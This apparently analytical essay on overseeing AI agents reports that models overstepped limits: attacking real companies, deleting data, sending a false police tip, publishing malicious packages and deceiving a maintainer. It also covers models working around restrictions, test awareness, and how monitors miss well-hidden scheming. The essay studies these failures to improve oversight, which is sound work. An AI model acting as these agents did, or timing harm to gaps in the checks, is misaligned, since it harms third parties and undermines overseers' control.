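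*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Yet both had records of it. Anthropic could later identify which model had sent the tip and what its task had been, and the police found it in their website's records, marked as spam. Only the spam label, not any check by Anthropic, kept the tip from reaching a detective.

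Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later. It describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it left out names and many details to protect the organisations involved.

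Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases it describes in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches and data collection, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but notes that users give agents vague tasks every day. The company is changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work.

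A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

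Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July and identified three of these incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked some runs that also had internet access. It found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

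Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts using a cascade. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but four incidents are a small test, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it began. The first stage would have missed any harm that left no trace of internet access, such as the deletion of an important local file.

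### The AI Security Institute's incident

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar case in a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

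AISI kept transcripts of the runs but had no monitor designed to watch them in real time. The actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days, until AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed all the transcripts using automated scans and expert readers.

The nine runs are a 21% rate in this test, not the chance that Mythos 5 would do this on any task. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where the prompt was correct.

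The delays in these cases varied widely:

| Incident | When it happened | When the overseers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of the three attacks Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |

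The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Others may have gone unnoticed for longer, so AISI is auditing its past evaluations.

None of these agents needed a gap in the checks to overstep. Haiku would presumably have sent the tip even if someone had planned to read the transcript the next morning. But the gap meant nobody could stop an action before it took effect, or warn the people affected soon afterwards.

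### From reading logs later to watching runs live

Both organisations have moved towards checks that can stop an agent during a run. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and it is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI described its recent security changes and remaining work in a blog post of 1 October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

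Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the main incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The permission check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. Giving a monitor more of the log therefore may not improve it when the extra text is the agent's own account of what it is doing.

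A model tested before wider use still needs monitoring afterwards. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before giving the model broad access to its internal systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. Such behaviour was also rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the model, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 cases, but a short review would be unlikely to include many of them.

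### Do models behave differently when they think someone is testing them?

A model can adjust its behaviour for a test only if it has some idea that it is being tested. Models often do, and they don't always mention it. Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview lists a rate of about 29% for test awareness that the model did not put into words. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it, inferred who the human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

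A model's awareness that it is being tested may distort the results only slightly. Suppose a model recognises 29% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something harmful in 1% of the rest. The measured rate of harm would be 0.71% instead of 1%. The distortion would be much worse if the tests it recognised were mostly those that offered a chance to do something serious. If it recognised 90% of those, the measured rate among them would be only 0.1%.

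Whether awareness actually changes behaviour is harder to establish. Anthropic tried to find out by returning to points in the incident transcripts, editing the evidence in front of the model and running it again from there. The models responded differently:

- Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.
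- Opus 4.7 had known all along that its target was a real company. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had stopped during the original incident when it realised that its environment was real. In most of the reruns it continued.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so it isn't clear what they would do on a real system. But in September, AISI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

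In these cases, the belief that nothing was real seems to have made harmful actions more likely. The usual worry about test awareness is the opposite, that a model behaves well in a test and badly afterwards. Tests could therefore exaggerate the danger from a model that can tell a test from real work. A model that mistakes real work for a test is dangerous because it may take the same harmful actions when the effects are real.

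A model's statements about its situation are also poor evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too much on the models' own statements. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

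Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. This result covers answers to questions, not actions, but it is a reason to doubt a model's answers when it has evidence that an overseer will see them.

Together, these results are moderately good evidence that models notice when they are being tested and that their beliefs about the setting can affect what they do. They don't support the general claim that models behave well only when watched. To exploit sparse checks, an agent would need to know which steps a judge will read, which is different from suspecting a test.

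### Has an agent timed harm to fit the checks?

In its four incidents, Anthropic reports finding no attempts to evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The models also never tried to hide evidence of their actions. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. But it was deceiving the people who stood in the way of its task, and AISI does not describe it as hiding from AISI's own monitoring.

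Agents can also conceal their actions in other settings. In case studies published in July 2026, Anthropic described one agent altering records and another hiding a change to some code. Hiding a change and working out a timeline of overseers' activities are some of the abilities an agent would need to choose when to do harm, but this doesn't show that any agent has combined them.

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents, the largest published search for scheming. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. No real conversation reached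 the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. OpenAI did find agents that too readily worked around restrictions to achieve what a user had asked for, much like Anthropic's "persistence".

This is good evidence against frequent and clumsy scheming. It is very little evidence about whether agents time their scheming for gaps in monitoring, because the monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic and left few gaps. Any effect of gaps would be easier to see by comparing checked and unchecked work, as Zou did for air pollution. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI agents.

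### Why an absence of alerts proves little

Finding no alerts in a sample limits the possible rate of only the harms that the monitor can recognise. If the monitor never missed such a harm, ten million trajectories without a top-level alert would put its rate below about three in ten million, by the rule of three. If the monitor recognised only one hidden scheme in 1,000, up to 3,000 of those trajectories could contain one. If it recognised none, even a very large sample without alerts would set no limit on how many trajectories contained one.

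Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is scheming, and a model that isn't scheming never sets off the highest alert. If a scheming model had a 99% chance of setting off that alert within five months, five months of silence would lower the suspicion to about 0.1%. If it hid well enough to have only a 10% chance, the same silence would lower the suspicion only to about 9%. Silence therefore does least to rule out well-hidden scheming, which is the problem that worries overseers most.

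The monitor's usefulness depends on how well it recognises well-hidden problems, and there is little published evidence on that. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. That is a useful check, but employees can report only what they notice. Deliberate tests by staff are better evidence because staff know what they planted, provided the company also counts the tests the monitor missed. The monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it monitors, since OpenAI built both. OpenAI also runs older models over the same trajectories, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

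The unmonitored traffic is a smaller problem, but not a negligible one. If 0.1% of trajectories went unmonitored, that would be 10,000 in every ten million. These trajectories also aren't a random sample, because they come mainly from custom or local set-ups. An agent might be able to recognise such a set-up, and good behaviour everywhere else wouldn't show how it behaves there. OpenAI says it is working to close this gap.

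The absence of reported problems in past models may also become weaker evidence about newer ones. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken, and in December AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

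## How should a limited budget of checks be spent?

An overseer with a limited budget should first set aside enough for a careful check before every irreversible action, because such actions are usually few and a later check can't repair the damage. A cheap judge can screen the other steps, and a small random audit can catch some of what the judge misses.

An example with invented figures shows what each part contributes. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 steps, 100 of them irreversible. A strong judge costs 20 units per step and has a recall of 0.95. A cheap judge costs 1 unit, has a recall of 0.8 and flags 5% of harmless steps. If just one step is harmful, four plans compare like this:

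| Plan | Cost in units | Chance of catching the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge on every step | 200,000 | 95% |
| Strong judge on a random 5% of steps | 10,000 | about 5% |
| Cascade | about 20,000 | 76% |
| Cascade, plus strong judge on every irreversible step and on 1% of unflagged steps | about 24,000 | 95% if irreversible, 76% if reversible |

In the cascade, the cheap judge uses half the units, and the strong judge's review of about 500 false alarms uses the other half. The 76% is 0.8 × 0.95, which assumes the two judges' errors are independent. The combined plan uses another 2,000 units on the irreversible steps and about 1,900 on the audit. It protects irreversible steps as well as the first plan does, with about an eighth of the units.

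The results are quite different if the harm is reversible and of a kind that the cheap judge never flags:

| Plan | One harmful step | A hundred harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge on every step | 95% | almost 100% |
| Strong judge on a random 5% of steps | about 5% | 99% |
| Cascade | 0% | 0% |
| Combined plan | about 1% | 62% |

The last column gives the chance of catching at least one step, assuming the strong judge's misses are independent. The audit measures the cheap judge's miss rate and gives the firm a reasonable chance of noticing repeated harm, but it hardly helps against a single act. Auditing 5% of unflagged steps instead of 1% would take about 7,500 more units and raise the 62% chance to 99%.

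The firm could also drop the cheap judge, keep the check on irreversible steps and spend the rest of the 24,000 units on random strong checks. It would then catch a single harmful reversible step of any kind about 10% of the time. Adding the cheap judge raises that to 76% for harm it can recognise and lowers it to 1% for harm it can't. For single honest errors, the cheap judge is worth having unless nearly nine in ten are of a kind it can't recognise. This doesn't hold for an agent that deliberately chooses harm the judge can't recognise. The cheap judge's scores are also useful for cumulative tests, which need a score for every step.

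The combined plan uses few units only because irreversible steps are rare in the example. If a fifth of the steps were irreversible, it would use about 60,000 units. Irreversible steps also seem rare in much current work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface. Claude classified the actions from what it could see of each one, and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

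### Checking before an action or after it

An overseer can make the agent wait for a verdict before taking a step, or let it continue and review the step later. If the strong judge needs ten seconds per step, about as long as the slowest reasoning judge in Fan and colleagues' tests, waiting before all 10,000 steps would add 28 hours, while waiting only before the 100 irreversible ones would add 17 minutes.

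A check before destructive actions can prevent damage even when the agent has misunderstood the situation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. The agents often accepted the blame and damaged correct work. Intercepting irreversible actions reduced this damage by about 72%, although it did less than other measures to stop the agents from accepting the blame.

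Later review can prevent lasting harm only if someone can still undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has saved the complete earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A backup can therefore restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak.

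Undoing an agent's change can also do new damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a small file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the second edit every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file alone if both had changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. Delaying a review gives people more time to add work that undoing the agent's change could erase.

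Saved copies also have gaps and expire. Claude Code saves files before each user request so the user can restore them, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't cover changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). By default, Claude Code deletes a session's copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip, and by then copies from that session would normally have expired.

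### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A later review also depends on a complete log that the agent can't change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission check blocks changes to session transcripts by default and has a rule against disabling logging. This helps, but the transcripts are on the machine where the agent works, and the check sometimes misses things. A firm would be safer if the software that carries out the agent's actions recorded each one and immediately sent the record to a separate system that the agent has no permission to write to. The agent then couldn't alter the record even if the permission check failed completely.

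A complete log of an agent's actions may not show that anything went wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of an agent that leaks data by following instructions an outsider planted in something it read. The log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the agent reads them, although this takes time and isn't perfect.

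Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shields the real one. Customers' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

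Claude Code's auto mode divides actions into three tiers, partly by whether someone can review and reverse them later:

| Type of action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Reading files and searching code, or anything the user's own rules allow | None |
| Editing files in the project folder | None |
| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | An AI model decides |

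Anthropic lets edits in the project folder go ahead because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. But edits to some files in that folder, such as the version history and the agent's own settings, go to the model for review even if one of the user's rules would allow them. Very broad user rules, such as permission to run any shell command, don't apply in auto mode.

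In the last tier, the model looks more closely at what the action would destroy. By default it blocks Claude from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but it lets Claude delete a computing job that Claude started in the same session. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes runs, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the model. Some actions are treated more strictly. For example, Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

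Customers add tiers of their own. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid the deletion of whole folder trees. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, which can't be taken back once read. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the product, but the choices are sensible.

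Such tiers can fail in cases like the billing agent's. It deleted the folder with a shell command, so the model would have checked that step. But the agent's edits to the date code would go through unchecked because version control can restore the old code, even though it can't take back bills the program has already sent. A firm could require a careful check before the edited program goes into use, and Claude Code blocks releases to live systems by default.

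### When an action is in the wrong tier

In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, from the hosting service Railway. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion request. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it had decided that deletion would help fix an unrelated problem.

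A user could undo the same deletion for 48 hours on Railway's website, but a deletion requested through the API took effect at once. Anyone who had put the action in the reversible tier because of the website would have been wrong about the route the agent used. The backups also seemed to be gone, although Railway later recovered all the data. Railway (2026) has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. A firm that relies on this delay has to review deletions within two days.

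Even a reversible action can do serious harm. PocketOS got its data back but had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) suggests asking what it would cost to undo an action, as well as whether it can be undone. If that cost has no acceptable limit, the agent can ask a person before it acts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, also recommends considering the stakes and how much the agent can do.

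In the worked example, suppose the firm wrongly puts ten of the 100 irreversible steps in the reversible tier, which it reviews only after the steps have run. If harm were equally likely at each irreversible step, the firm would then prevent about 86% of harmful irreversible steps instead of 95%. It couldn't prevent any harm from the ten misclassified steps. The opposite mistake mostly wastes money and time. Treating 500 reversible steps as irreversible would cost about 9,400 extra units and add nearly an hour and a half of waiting.

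Treating an unfamiliar action as irreversible is therefore sensible, and Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does this. But familiar actions are also hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. For 481 of these, they could compare the ratings with hints published by the tools' developers, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. The ratings and hints conflicted for 118 tools. For 20 of them, the hints would have let an agent go ahead where the draft ratings required approval, and for 41 it was the other way round.

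Shaad Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI model. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. This suggests that people can easily underestimate how hard an action is to undo. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it. The comparison doesn't give an accuracy rate for either set of ratings, because Sufi is one of the paper's authors and nobody had established the right answers.

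A tool's name may not show whether its action can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, closing a browser tab lost an unsaved draft in Safari, while Chromium and Firefox could restore it. None of the three could restore a draft written in a rich-text editor. So a firm should test whether its undo procedure works on its own systems before it relies on later review.

### Needing fewer checks

An agent that can't delete files needs no check on deletions. Removing that permission is also more reliable than a judge with a recall of 0.95, as long as the restriction works. Claude Cowork, for example, can give an agent a folder where it can read and change files but not delete them. With such access, the billing agent would have had to find another way to free disk space or ask someone.

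Restricting what an agent can do can also reduce how often it has to ask for permission. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets commands change files only in the project folder and blocks network access unless someone allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure harm, but people could give each request more attention if there are fewer of them.

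A restriction also works when a judge would be misled about what the user wants. In one of Anthropic's security exercises, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, checking the user's intentions would have revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could access would have reliably prevented the harm.

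The PocketOS agent had far more access than it needed. Railway offers tokens for a single project, but the one the agent found covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest one to create. A firm could go further and change an agent's access during a task. The billing agent could look for the fault with read-only access to the database, then get permission to change specific records only after someone approved its plan.

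Narrow permissions can't prevent all harm, because an agent needs some access to be useful. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak the data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project folder can still damage it. An approved connection may also allow more than intended. Anthropic had to tighten Claude Cowork's network rules after an outsider showed that files could leave through a destination it had approved.

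### Friction and privacy

Stricter checks can stop agents from doing useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that refused any action without a good enough way to undo it, using six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the filter prevented. Sending the refused actions to a strong judge instead would probably block less useful work.

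Asking for approval less often interrupts users less but can let more attacks through. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A broad rule would have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs a total of 1,904 times and stopped all 29 attacks that they could link to a specific action. A rule covering only high-severity actions would have interrupted the same harmless runs 1,087 times but stopped only nine of the attacks. Without the assumption that ordinary web visits are possible leaks, the broad rule would have stopped 18.

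Too many approval requests can lead people to switch the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. An overseer should weigh this risk before adding each extra request.

An automatic check can reduce interruptions without necessarily making harm more common. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the check.

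Privacy is a harder problem for later review. A useful log of the billing agent's work might contain customers' names and payments, and both the judge and the auditors would need to read some of it. Even if the agent runs in a sandbox, its instructions and the files it reads still go to the company that provides the model. A firm has a reason to keep its logs for a long time because it may discover harm months later, but every extra month increases the risk that someone will misuse or steal them.

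Firms can limit who may open the logs and remove details the judge doesn't need. For example, Claude Code's permission check processes less private data because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, but the missing information can lead it to allow forbidden actions. Privacy rules can also make a judge's work harder to verify. They prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the actions behind the 0.8% estimate, so the estimate depends on Claude's classifications and the checks Anthropic could make with its internal data.
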